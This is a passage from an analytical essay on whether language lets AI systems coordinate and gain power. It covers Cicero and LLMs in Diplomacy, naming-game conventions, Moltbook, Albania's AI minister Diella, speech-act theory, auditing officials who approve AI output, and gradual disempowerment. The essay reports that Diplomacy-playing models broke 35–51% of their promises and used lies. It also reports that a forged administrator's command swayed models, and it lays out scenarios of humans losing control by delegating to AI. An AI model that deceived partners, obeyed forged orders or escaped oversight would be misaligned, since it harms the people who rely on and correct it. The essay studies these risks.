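A random sample of 60 letters has a 95% chance of including a point that 5% of the letters make. Reading the sample at the Scottish reviewers' pace would take about half an hour. The auditor should read the letters before seeing the summary, to avoid being influenced by it. The Scottish evaluation is good evidence that human checking finds omissions, since human checkers found the 793 cases. But the reviewers found it exhausting to agree on the list of themes, and said afterwards that they should have trusted the AI's list more. They would also have preferred not to check every answer. Checking a random sample would suit them, as long as somebody keeps doing it even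 after years of good results.

Like a poll, a sample of 60 letters will probably miss a point that only one letter in a thousand makes (the chance of finding it is about 6%). It would be better to show each resident how the AI classified their letter and let them object. Tessler and colleagues similarly suggest that the Habermas Machine could show people its predictions of their preferences and let them correct any errors. Both ideas rely on the people who know best what they meant, but neither has much evidence behind it yet.

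The right to amend is also of little use to a councillor who gets a 400-page draft from the clerk the night before the vote. The councillor could use their own AI to check the draft for mistakes before voting, preferably a different model from the one that wrote it. In Estonia, a member of the public built an AI tool that does this for legislation. According to Stokel-Walker, it found wording that let online casinos avoid tax, which cost the state about €2 million a month.

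## Language models that negotiate and form conventions

A councillor who uses one AI to check another's draft assumes that the two won't work together against the council. Harari's coordination premise gives a reason to worry that they might, because if language is what lets human strangers cooperate in large numbers, it might do the same for AI systems. Turing likewise expected machines to sharpen their wits by conversing. Researchers have since watched AI systems bargain, settle on shared habits and post on a social network of their own, which provides some evidence of what language lets them do together.

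### How Cicero played Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy is a hard test of bargaining because no promise in it is binding. Seven players each run a European power, and a player who gets 18 of the 34 supply centres wins. Every turn, they negotiate in private and then submit their orders at the same time. All units are equally strong, so an attack often needs support from another player's unit. But only one player can win outright, and betrayal is common.

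In 2022, Meta's program Cicero became the first AI to play the full game of Diplomacy at a human level. It had a planning module that chose moves and a dialogue module that wrote messages (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, 2022). The dialogue module was a small language model trained on nearly 13 million messages from online games.

"Intents" connected the two modules. Each intent listed the moves Cicero planned to make and those it wanted its partner to make. If Cicero planned to enter Bulgaria with Austria's support, the dialogue module turned that into a polite request to Austria. Filters then removed messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or revealed too much. The planner recalculated whenever Cicero sent or received a message.

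To plan, Cicero had to predict the other players' orders. It assumed that each player would try to maximise

expected result − λ × distance from typical human play

Typical human play meant what a person would probably do, given the board and the conversation so far. The larger λ was, the more closely the planner's predictions followed typical human play rather than whichever moves would gain a player the most. Messages affected the plan by changing which moves counted as typical. In one example, Cicero, playing France, offered England a truce. When England accepted, the planner put the chance of an English retreat at 85%, and Cicero pulled its own fleet back. When England asked it to give up two territories as well, Cicero kept its armies where they were, because leaving would have made it too vulnerable. During play, Cicero only estimated whether a player would gain by breaking a promise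 and had no separate way to detect lies.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league, and the other players didn't know it was an AI. It scored 25.8% on average, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of players with more than one game. Negotiations lasted only five minutes a turn, which Bakhtin and colleagues suspect helped hide its mistakes.

Some of Cicero's apparent skill with words came from its planner. Experts rated 37% of its messages as notably good by human standards, compared with 21% of messages from a version of the dialogue module that received neither the plan nor the state of the board.

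### Taking away Cicero's words

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 new games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero. The copies had 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games by chance, but they won 20. With each of the seven powers, Cicero also finished with more supply centres on average than people did.

The researchers measured persuasion by having people enter their planned moves before negotiating, then comparing these with their final orders. A suggestion succeeded if the other player made the suggested move without having planned it. People's suggestions to other people succeeded 21.1% of the time, and Cicero's suggestions to people 10.9% of the time. Distrust may explain part of the gap, since these players knew that some opponents were AI and became good at telling which. They suspected that 14.4%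 of Cicero's messages were lies, twice the rate for messages from people. Yet Cicero seems to have broken promises less often than people did, although about half of the broken promises flagged by the researchers' software were false alarms.

The researchers also ran 180 games between copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four couldn't. Depending on the game, the three sent ordinary messages, only messages about moves, or random lines from old games. The best kind of message gained a copy 0.2 more supply centres than random lines did, which could easily be chance. Playing France instead of Russia gained it 2.8 more. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero wins through strategy and hasn't mastered communication.

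This is convincing for games among copies, but copies share a planner, so each can predict the others fairly well without hearing from them. Talk seems to matter more between people. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 4,000 games between humans and found that players who discussed concrete moves, built rapport or gave reasons tended to gain more centres in the same game year. The correlations were weak (0.24 at most), and players who are doing well may simply find more people willing to talk to them.

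An AI can also form alliances without words. Meta built another program, Diplodocus, for a version of Diplomacy that forbids messages. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Diplodocus repeatedly found strategies that experienced people avoid, such as playing Germany mainly as a naval power. One human opponent copied a milder form of its alliance strategy and matched its performance for much of a tournament, but found the full version "uncomfortably committal".

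### Diplomacy without a special planner

Cicero is now dated. Its dialogue module was tiny by current standards, and later models have out-argued debating champions. They can also play Diplomacy without a separate planning module, though at first they played badly. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), only three of the models tested could finish even a minimal version of the game.

Later that year, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, enabled much smaller models to finish whole games, largely by giving them a better description of the board, including nearby enemies and every legal move. Each model they compared played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. The scoring rewarded surviving, holding centres and winning early. OpenAI's o3 had the highest average score, 41.2, and the lowest was 29.4.

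Instructions made a large difference. Small models wasted many turns by not moving their units. When the researchers told Devstral-Small in forceful terms to attack, it won nine games out of ten instead of three, though its English was presumably just as good under either set of instructions.

Negotiation may even have held back the best player, o3. In games without messages, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points, but with messages it led by only 0.65, which could be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it less likely to take their territory. But there were so few games that the lead may not have changed at all.

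In a separate analysis, another LLM judged that four of the models broke between 35% and 51% of their promises. Promises to support another player's units were the least likely to be kept. The researchers also had models play an isolated Turkey that had to win over six hostile powers, all played by the small model Mistral-Small. Appeals to reason, empathy and fairness mostly failed, while lies and apologies did better. A forged administrator's command telling the recipient to obey shifted allegiances more than twice as far as the most effective of these. Stronger models may be harder to fool, but a population that breaks a third of its promises and follows forged orders would struggle to cooperate for long.

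All these opponents were models, and nobody seems to have published a comparable test against people. Models have since become much better at long tasks, so the best of them can probably match Cicero now.

A language model can evidently do the planning itself. *DipLLM* (2025) describes one that learned to play without messages and outperformed specialised programs after training on relatively little data. Language and planning are therefore less clearly separated than in Cicero, which had a module for each. They are still different abilities, since Diplodocus planned well without exchanging messages, and Devstral-Small could write good messages while leaving its armies in place.

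### How 24 agents agree on a letter

Diplomacy mixes cooperation with rivalry. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, which appeared in *Science Advances* in 2025, removed the rivalry. They used a naming game, in which players try to choose the same name as a partner without agreeing on it beforehand. A typical population was 24 copies of one LLM, and the names were ten letters of the alphabet. In each interaction:

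1. The experimenters pick two agents at random.
2. Each agent chooses a letter without seeing the other's choice.
3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. Each agent sees what its partner chose. It remembers only its last five interactions.

The instructions tell an agent to maximise its own points and don't mention that it belongs to a population. Two agents that choose at random have a one-in-ten chance of matching, so each loses 35 points on average (0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50). But an agent that has just matched nearly always keeps its letter, and one that has just failed nearly always switches to its partner's. A letter that gets a few lucky matches early therefore spreads. With three of the four models tested, the whole population had settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round. Populations of 200 also reached agreement.

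The letters are all equally good, so each should win equally often, but some won much more often than others. In some cases, the individual agents already had a preference. In others, the bias appeared only after they had interacted. With just two letters, Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from a coin toss. The difference showed up in agents that had failed twice:

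| First interaction | Second interaction | Chance of choosing M next |
|---|---|---|
| Chose Q, partner chose M | Chose M, partner chose Q | 55% |
| Chose M, partner chose Q | Chose Q, partner chose M | 85% |

These histories are mirror images, so an unbiased agent that favoured M after one of them would favour Q just as strongly after the other. This agent favoured M after both. That made M slightly more common, so agents choosing it matched more often, and its lead grew until the whole population used M.

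The researchers then tested how many agents it took to overturn a convention. They took populations that had already agreed on a letter and added agents that always chose the other one. In experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% can change a convention. With LLMs, the share needed ranged from 2% (one agent among 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population had started with. With Llama 3.1, populations that started with the weaker letter abandoned it without any added agents.

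This is good evidence that AI systems can coordinate without anyone directing them, but not that their language ability makes this possible. The agents only exchanged single letters, with no discussion, and a simple mathematical model whose players only remember past names reaches agreement in much the same way. The game also leaves out the hard part of most cooperation, because no agent could gain at another's expense.

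The collective bias could still matter for control. Suppose 24 councils use the same LLM to negotiate joint contracts, and the LLMs come to favour one of two standard clauses. Each council could test its own LLM, find that it has no preference between the clauses, and still end up with the one the LLMs favour collectively. A supplier that controlled a few of the agents might switch them all to the other clause. Nobody knows whether this would happen with clauses that cost someone money, and Ashery and colleagues say the next step is to study more realistic conventions than letters.

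### Who was posting on Moltbook?

Moltbook, a discussion site where only AI agents were supposed to post, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, its agents seemed to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, written manifestos against humanity and invented a secret language. Elon Musk called it the very early stages of the singularity. The agents' behaviour looked much like Harari's account of human history, in which strangers come together around shared stories.

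People were behind much of the activity on Moltbook. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites security researchers who found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. 404 Media found that people could also post directly as any agent.

Li used the timing of posts to estimate how much of the activity was autonomous. The agents' software wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, and a person disrupts this rhythm by telling an agent to post right away. For each account with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, and one with very uneven gaps scores above 1. Of 9,838 accounts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li counts as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li counts as human-influenced. The other 29.9% were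 unclear. Li also traced six themes that had made headlines, including the religion and the manifestos, and none began with a clearly autonomous account.

The percentages are less reliable than they look. An agent that wakes on schedule can skip a post, which makes its timing irregular without human involvement, and a person can schedule spam to go out every four hours. Li's main check was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents, but the paper contradicts itself about whether the human-influenced or the autonomous accounts came back first. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) takes the more cautious view that public data alone can't settle how much was human prompting.

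Configuration files are another sign of human control besides timing. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write these files to set what an agent believes, how it writes and which topics it discusses. *Form Without Function* (2026) notes that every agent also runs instructions from the platform's own files. An owner who can reverse an agent's opinions by editing a file controls what it argues, even if it posts only while the owner is asleep. But some owners have less control because they leave their agents a lot of freedom.

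The agents also did little together. When one commented on another's post, the other reciprocated about 1% of the time, according to Li, compared with 20% to 30% in human networks. The clearest case of coordination was four accounts that wrote about a third of the comments Li examined in that part of the study, nearly all on one day and often seconds apart. Li thinks one person probably ran them to post spam.

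*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) examined a larger sample of over 4 million posts and found many of the same statistical patterns as in human communities, such as a few posts getting most of the attention. These patterns can arise without cooperation. However, *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) acknowledges that agents' social behaviour might look very different from human conversation, in which case counting replies could miss it.

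Meta agreed to buy Moltbook in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents* quotes a Meta executive who values it as a registry of agents "verified and tethered to human owners". Meta seems more interested in agents that run errands for people than in an independent society of machines.

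### What else human cooperation needed

People who cooperate in large numbers rely on much more than language. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that share irrigation water, fishing grounds and forests. In the arrangements that lasted, people usually monitored one another and punished those who took too much. Cooperation also requires some shared goals, a memory of who kept their word, and material resources. Language helps with all of these, but soldiers who communicate well will still desert if they have no food.

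The AI populations in these studies had some of these things, mostly because people supplied them.

| Population | Shared interests | Memory | Enforcement | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy players | Temporary, since only one can win | The game so far | Retaliation on the board | Armies and fleets in a game |
| Naming-game agents | Complete, since both gain or both lose | Five interactions | Points set by the experimenters | None |
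| Moltbook agents | No common goal | Files that owners and their software keep | The site's operators and the agents' owners | Computers and accounts that belong to people |

Moltbook had the best language and the largest population, but the least cooperation. Its membership was also unstable, and 474 of 629 accounts that Li had classed as autonomous early on posted nothing in the later part of the study. The naming-game agents cooperated perfectly with hardly any language, because the experimenters had given them identical interests. Language lets one AI make another an offer, but it doesn't give the other a reason to accept it or to keep its side of the bargain. So even if the coordination premise is right about humans, AI systems won't necessarily gain the same power by learning to talk.

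Harari could reply that AI systems need less help than human strangers do. Thousands of copies of one model might have similar goals and predict one another well, as the copies of Cicero apparently could. This is a serious possibility, but the danger would then come from similarity, and language would matter much less. Bakhtin and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which programs that practised only with each other developed a language people couldn't interpret and still did their task well. Similarity also doesn't guarantee common interests. The six copies of Devstral-Small had identical networks but still competed because the game had put them on different sides.

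AI cooperation is already useful inside companies. Li mentions Microsoft's AutoGen, which lets teams of agents collaborate on complex tasks with little human oversight. The company running such a team gives it a common goal, keeps its records and pays for the computers. Near-human language ability helps because the agents can brief one another in plain English and a manager can read what they wrote. The company is the first to gain any extra power, and keeps it as long as someone there can still redirect the team.

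Agents with different owners could also cooperate on a large scale by relying on human institutions instead of building their own. Suppose two towns' LLMs agree that the towns will split the cost of a swimming pool, and one town then refuses to pay. The other town can sue, so the LLMs don't need a police force. But a court would first ask whether anybody had authorised the LLMs to make the agreement.

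## Albania's AI minister and whether AI words can carry authority

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join the government as a minister and take charge of public procurement, the contracts that the state awards to private firms. Harari's argument faces the objection that words decide nothing unless the speaker has authority. A best man can't marry a couple, for example, even if he says the same words as the officiant. A minister does have authority, so the appointment seemed to overcome the objection.

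Diella, whose name means "sun", began as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's online services portal. Dawn reported that Rama told a meeting of his Socialist Party that Diella would take all decisions on public tenders and make them "100-percent corruption-free". Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) quotes his later explanation that technology has no friends, doesn't accept coffee and isn't afraid of reprisals, whereas Albania is a country of cousins.

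### What the president signed

Albania's president appoints ministers on the prime minister's proposal, so Rama's announcement couldn't appoint anyone. The president's decree of 12 September appointed Rama. In AI World's translation, the decree's second article also makes him responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister. Three days later the president approved a cabinet of 16 that didn't include Diella, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025).

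Diella had no right to speak in parliament either. Rama gave it part of his own speaking time when he presented his programme on 18 September, as Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* describes. The screens showed an avatar in folk costume, with the line "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Opposition members banged on their desks and walked out. Their leader, Sali Berisha, had already asked who would control Diella and promised to go to the Constitutional Court, Channels TV reported.

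Thirty-nine opposition members brought the case, and the Court ruled against them on 8 October 2026. 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) summarises the reasons, which the Court published a month later. The Court held that it couldn't review the disputed passages in this kind of case because they concerned one named office-holder and laid down no general rule. It also found that the members hadn't shown that anyone had taken a power away from them. The Court therefore did not rule on whether a government may have an AI minister.

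The court described Diella, the virtual minister, as an AI program with no legal capacity or rights, according to the ruling quoted in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). It therefore held that the rules about who can be a minister didn't apply to Diella. It also held that Diella wasn't a ministry, because it had no organisation, property or legal responsibility. Two judges dissented, arguing that a minister has to be a human being who answers for decisions politically and legally, and that presenting Diella as one was more than a matter of image.

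The opposition lost largely because Diella isn't a minister, which is roughly what they had argued, but the ruling did establish some principles useful to them. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the Court held that a technological system can't create, extend, transfer or replace the powers that the law gives to officials. Whoever holds a power remains responsible for how they use AI, and institutions must be able to suspend a system if someone may have tampered with its data. These principles establish who is to blame for a bad contract, but not who chooses the winning bidder.

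### What Diella has decided

Nobody has shown that Diella has decided any tender. DW found no evidence in October 2025 that it had a real decision-making role. Nearly a year later, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reported that the investigative network BIRN had found its role in tenders unclear, and that the head of procurement described it as still in development. In a video the government released in November 2026, the avatar says its task is to "contribute" to transforming procurement, a weaker claim than the earlier "all decisions" (the text is in 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*). *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (Kokonozi, 2026) reports that a second procurement assistant, Gjoni, is due soon.

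Diella has been used much more on the portal. *Kryeministri Rama*, from Tv Klan, reports that people have been able to request 19 services by voice since the end of October. According to the avatar's script, there are about 20,000 interactions a day, and Diella has helped issue more than 160,000 documents since January 2025. Those documents get their legal force from the state's electronic seal, so a certificate would be just as valid if a clerk had filled in the form.

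Prosecutors are investigating the agency that built Diella. bne IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* reports that its director and deputy director face charges of breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation. Nobody has been indicted, and the suspect tenders don't include Diella's development. Even so, a program that can't take a bribe still depends on the people who choose its data and maintain it, and bribing them could work just as well.

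Diella is therefore poor evidence that AI can take over a government's decisions, because it doesn't seem to have been given any. It better supports the objection that AI lacks the standing for its words to carry authority. A prime minister publicly called it a minister, and it still couldn't award a contract. Being taken for a member of the government hasn't given the actor Anila Bisha that power either. She is suing over the use of her face and voice for the avatar, and says strangers now call her Diella and think she is in the government.

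### Saying, doing and causing

The philosopher J. L. Austin worked out why in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). Suppose the chair of a procurement committee says, "The contract goes to Firm B." Austin would distinguish three acts here:

- The *locutionary* act is saying a sentence with that meaning.
- The *illocutionary* act is what the chair does in saying it, namely awarding the contract. Verdicts, appointments and promises are other examples.
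- The *perlocutionary* act is what the chair brings about by saying it, such as bankrupting Firm C.

A visitor who wandered into the meeting and said the same sentence would perform the first act but not the second. Austin called such failures misfires. In one of his examples, a man walks up to a new ship, smashes the bottle against it and announces that he names it the *Mr. Stalin*. The ship doesn't get that name, because nobody had chosen him to name it. The visitor's words might still have an effect, though, if the owner of Firm C overheard them and sold the factory in a panic.

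This limits the standing objection. The chatbots that changed people's minds about policies and candidates did so through what they wrote, and they needed no standing for that. An AI without any official position could in principle persuade a whole committee to choose Firm B. The objection keeps only the award itself in human hands, and only if the people entitled to make it are still choosing.

### Can an AI assert anything?

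Some philosophers think AI systems can't perform illocutionary acts at all, even if they are properly appointed. Most of the debate is about assertion, where a speaker puts something forward as true. Assertion is an easier case than a verdict because people can do it without holding any office.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that anything capable of assertion must produce outputs whose function is to describe the world, and must be open to sanction by those it deals with. A base model doesn't meet the first condition because it only continues text. Post-training that rewards correct answers may give a model's outputs a descriptive function. But assertion is a social practice with rules, and a speaker who can't be penalised for breaking them isn't really taking part. If Mary keeps telling Jack things that aren't true, she loses his trust and perhaps his friendship, whereas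 a chatbot that does the same loses nothing when Jack closes the window.

This seems right about most current chatbots, but the requirement has little to do with language ability. A model could write superbly and fail it, while an agent that writes much worse might meet it if it had a reputation and a deposit to lose.

In *Chatting with Bots* (2024), Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne take seriously both the reasons for thinking that chatbots assert things and the reasons for doubting it, and conclude that we need an intermediate category, proto-assertion. The idea comes from how children learn to assert. A toddler who announces that there is a dog in the garden is doing something like asserting, and we may well go and look, but we don't hold the toddler to it as we would an adult. On this view, there is currently no yes-or-no answer to whether an AI "really" asserts things. That is plausible for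 conversation but less helpful for public decisions, where a contract either has been awarded or hasn't.

Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts*, takes a harder line:

1. LLMs can't learn or understand causal relations.
2. A theory of mind, the grasp of what others think and want, is a theory about causes, so LLMs don't have one.
3. To perform a speech act, a speaker must intend the audience to recognise what the speaker is trying to do, which takes a theory of mind.
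4. So LLMs can't perform speech acts.

LLMs do fairly well on tests of theory of mind, but Tiehen thinks they do so by a different mechanism from the human one. The first step of the argument is the hardest to accept, because agents now spend hours at a time doing something that looks very much like learning about causes by intervening. To track down a fault in a large program, an agent changes one thing, runs the program again and sees what happens.

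Even if the argument is sound, it may not apply to the acts that matter most here. P. F. Strawson pointed out in 1964 that some speech acts depend on the speaker's intentions and others on an established procedure. A warning depends on what the speaker means. But an automated system can send a driver a parking fine without anyone having thought about that driver, and the driver still owes the money. The law makes the fine valid, so an AI with no mind could issue a verdict if the law provided for it.

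A promise or a statement commits the speaker and entitles the listener to something. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr (2025) asks who is bound when a chatbot makes a promise. Löhr argues that treating the chatbot as a mere proxy for its owner doesn't answer this, and that the chatbot itself looks like the best candidate. If so, either we are wrong to think that chatbots speak, or we have to broaden our idea of responsibility.

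Courts seem to find this easier than philosophers do. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called a remarkable submission. Löhr could reply that liability isn't the only issue, since the passenger got money but still can't say who gave him their word. That may be true, but for collective decisions it matters more that somebody has to pay, because an organisation that pays for its AI's statements has a reason to check them.

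### Signing what the machine writes

None of this protects people very well, because humans can lend their standing to an AI. Butlin and Viebahn accept that AI systems can make proxy assertions on behalf of humans, much as a press officer speaks for a minister. Rama lent Diella his speaking time. An official who signs whatever an AI writes lends it something more valuable, because the AI then makes the decisions under the official's authority.

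Britain has worked this way for centuries, with humans in both roles. A bill becomes law only with royal assent, but no monarch has refused it since Queen Anne in 1708, so Parliament makes the decision even though the monarch has the formal standing. People accept this because voters can remove members of Parliament. If an AI took Parliament's place and a minister took the monarch's, voters could still remove the minister, but the next one might approve the same decisions.

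How could anyone tell whether an official is merely signing? The obvious evidence is how often the official overrides the system. In Poland, job centres used a program from 2014 to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks were free to overrule it. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. (The program scored answers to a questionnaire, so this kind of dependence doesn't require near-human language ability.)

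A low rate is suspicious but not conclusive, since an excellent system would need few corrections. It is more informative to look at *which* recommendations an official overrides. Suppose two officials each review 1,000 tenders, and the AI has picked the wrong firm in 50 of them:

| | Official A | Official B |
|---|---|---|
| Total overrides | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 36 of 50 (72%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |
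| Right recommendations overridden | 4 of 950 (0.4%) | 38 of 950 (4%) |

Officials A and B both approve 96% of the AI's recommendations. Official A does the job by judging each one on its merits, while Official B rejects one in 25 regardless of merit, perhaps to look conscientious.

In practice, an auditor has no list of the AI's wrong recommendations, but can plant some. If an auditor slips 20 bad recommendations into an official's pile and the official approves them all, the official is probably catching fewer than 14% of such errors, because anyone who caught more would have less than a 5% chance of missing all 20. A separate committee could also judge a random sample of tenders without seeing the AI's choices. Successful appeals by losing firms would also help identify errors, although firms that don't know why they lost may not appeal.

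The reasons for overriding the AI also matter. An official might reject its choice because the winning firm has just gone bankrupt, which wasn't in the system's data, or because the official's cousin owns the firm that came second. Rama's promise of incorruptible tenders depended on keeping officials from influencing the result, but the Constitutional Court wants human oversight. Albania can probably have some protection from corruption and some oversight if officials must publish a reason for every override, so that competitors and journalists can check whether overrides keep benefiting officials' relatives. It would also have to check approvals, because a corrupt official who has found a way to influence the AI would not need to override it.

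### Refusing to make AI a legal person

At Davos, Harari asked whether countries would recognise AIs as legal persons. Some US states had already refused, though their legislators seem to have been at least as concerned about personhood for rivers and lakes as for AI. A 2022 Idaho law rules out personhood for AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota changed its legal definition of "person" in 2023 to exclude much the same things. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, bodies of water, plants, the weather and astronomical objects.

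These states all still recognise corporations as persons, although a corporation has no body or feelings. The law does this because dealing with one company is much more convenient than dealing with 10,000 shareholders. So an AI's lack of consciousness isn't enough reason to refuse it the same status, though its skill with words doesn't justify granting it.

A better reason for refusing is that an AI person might have no human who can be held responsible for what it does. A corporation normally has human directors, who can be sued or sent to prison if they break the law badly enough. The owners of an AI person could give it a risky business and very little money, and when something went wrong the victims would have nobody worth suing. Air Canada's argument about its chatbot would have had a similar effect if it had succeeded.

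Personhood could also change the answer to Butlin and Viebahn's question. An AI that owned property would have something others could take away, which would make it at least partly open to sanction, though a fine might not change its behaviour. Its words would still carry more legal weight than before, even if its English had not improved.

A ban on personhood stops an AI from owning a bank account, suing a newspaper or donating to a politician in its own name, and makes it harder for owners to escape responsibility. It doesn't stop an AI from running a company that is a legal person in the ordinary way. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that US law may already allow somebody to set up a limited liability company, write an operating agreement that commits the company to follow a program's instructions, and then leave. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this. But if Argentina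 registers companies that run without humans, states such as Utah will have to decide whether they are dealing with a foreign company, which they would normally recognise, or with an AI, which they may not.

Legal personhood wouldn't make an AI a minister or a voter, since companies are legal persons and generally can't hold office or vote. Bans on AI personhood also don't stop an official from approving a thousand recommendations a year without reading them, because the official is a legal person and the signature is valid.

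## Gradual disempowerment and control lost by delegation

An official who approves an AI's recommendations without reading them may be acting sensibly each time, if the AI is nearly always right. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that many such choices could add up to a permanent loss of human control. In their scenario, people hand over one decision after another because the AI does the job better or more cheaply, and no AI has to seize power, lie or win an argument.

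### Why institutions look after people

Kulveit and colleagues think that economies, states and cultures currently give people a fair amount of what they want, for two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also need people to work, pay taxes and fight wars, so they can't neglect people too badly. This dependence is easy to overlook because every state so far has needed its citizens.

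The town clerk who retired, for example, lived in the town, paid its taxes and had to face the neighbours after an unpopular decision. No rule required the clerk to care about the swimming pool, but a clerk whose children swam there probably would. The LLM that took over the job has none of these ties, even if it follows every instruction.

The same thing could happen to the whole economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. Companies sell coffee because people want it, and people can buy it mostly because they earn wages. If AI did most of the work, most of those wages would disappear and companies would have less reason to make what people want. In the milder version, people live well on investments or government payments but have less and less influence over what the economy produces. In the worse version, AI-run businesses outbid them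 for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities while the economy booms.

States that live on oil revenue can ignore their citizens because they don't need to tax them. Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI profits to have a similar effect. Automated police and armies would remove another limit on governments, since human troops sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, as they did in Petrograd in 1917. A culture's harmful ideas have always depended on living people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out. AI systems that write and recommend things to one another could keep such an ideology going.

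Repairing one institution can weaken another. Suppose the government taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income. This replaces the lost wages, but it makes citizens dependent on a state that no longer relies on them for revenue.

The link between a state needing people and looking after them is real, but it seems looser than the argument requires. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners do little paid work and no fighting, yet politicians compete for their support because so many of them vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners have working children, and that they live under rules made by a state that needed workers. These cases suggest that the protection votes give people would outlast their jobs, but not how long it would last if the state needed hardly anyone.

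### The pressure to delegate

People might notice all this and refuse to hand over any more control. But Kulveit and colleagues think that companies and countries that kept humans in charge would fall behind competitors that didn't.

How fast this happens depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose AI-run firms have 1% of a market, and their sales grow by 10% a year relative to everyone else's. They would have half the market after about 48 years, which is plenty of time to pass a law. If their relative growth were 50% a year, it would take about 11 years. Nobody knows which growth rate is closer to the truth, and the rate probably varies a lot between industries.

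*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar process inside government. An institution comes to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so it delegates more. Its staff then lose the skills they would need to challenge the AI, and the arrangement becomes irreversible. Irreversibility is the most doubtful step. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that permanent disempowerment requires people to lose both their influence and any realistic means of getting it back. A benefits office that kept enough trained staff to work without its AI would still have those means, though it would be paying for people it seldom needed and could face pressure to cut them.

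Humans may also lose control while they still appear to be everywhere. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use LLMs in practice, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If the human members mostly go along with the AI, and the teams outperform people working without it, important work could drift away from human values even with a person in every team, and counting the jobs humans still hold wouldn't reveal the problem.

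### Where language does the work

Near-human language ability is what lets AI replace some of the people that institutions rely on. For others it is nearly irrelevant.

| People an institution relies on | How they can resist | What would replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks, lawyers and advisers | Object, delay, tell the press | Language ability and knowledge of procedure |
| Journalists and others who inform voters | Report what officials want to hide | Language ability and access to sources |
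| Factory and farm workers | Strike | Robots and planning |
| Police and soldiers | Refuse orders | Drones, surveillance and fast decisions |
| Taxpayers | Withhold money | AI companies that the state can tax |

Language matters most inside government, where much of the work is reading and writing. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who ask an AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law says. The politicians still vote, but the AI chooses the options they vote on, so it has the power that the clerk had over the pool committee. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) analyses an AI that can only advise, but whose influence over a person can grow because of its earlier advice. For example, a minister who has received good advice from an AI for three years will probably check its advice less carefully in the fourth.

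An LLM that writes very well could therefore replace a ministry's human staff, but not an army's soldiers. A government that used AI clerks would still have to worry about its human soldiers mutinying.

### Feeds and trading programs

Programs that can't hold a conversation have already changed collective outcomes. In 2018 Facebook changed the formula that ranks posts to favour those that provoked comments and shares. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, citing internal documents, that a Polish party's social media team had gone from 50% negative posts to 80%. The team blamed the new formula, which gave angry posts more readers.

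The effect on voters is harder to establish. In an experiment around the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. This substantially changed what they saw, but had no measurable effect on how polarised they were. That result is compatible with the finding about parties. Parties write the same posts for everybody, so an experiment that changes only some users' feeds can't detect the formula's effect on parties.

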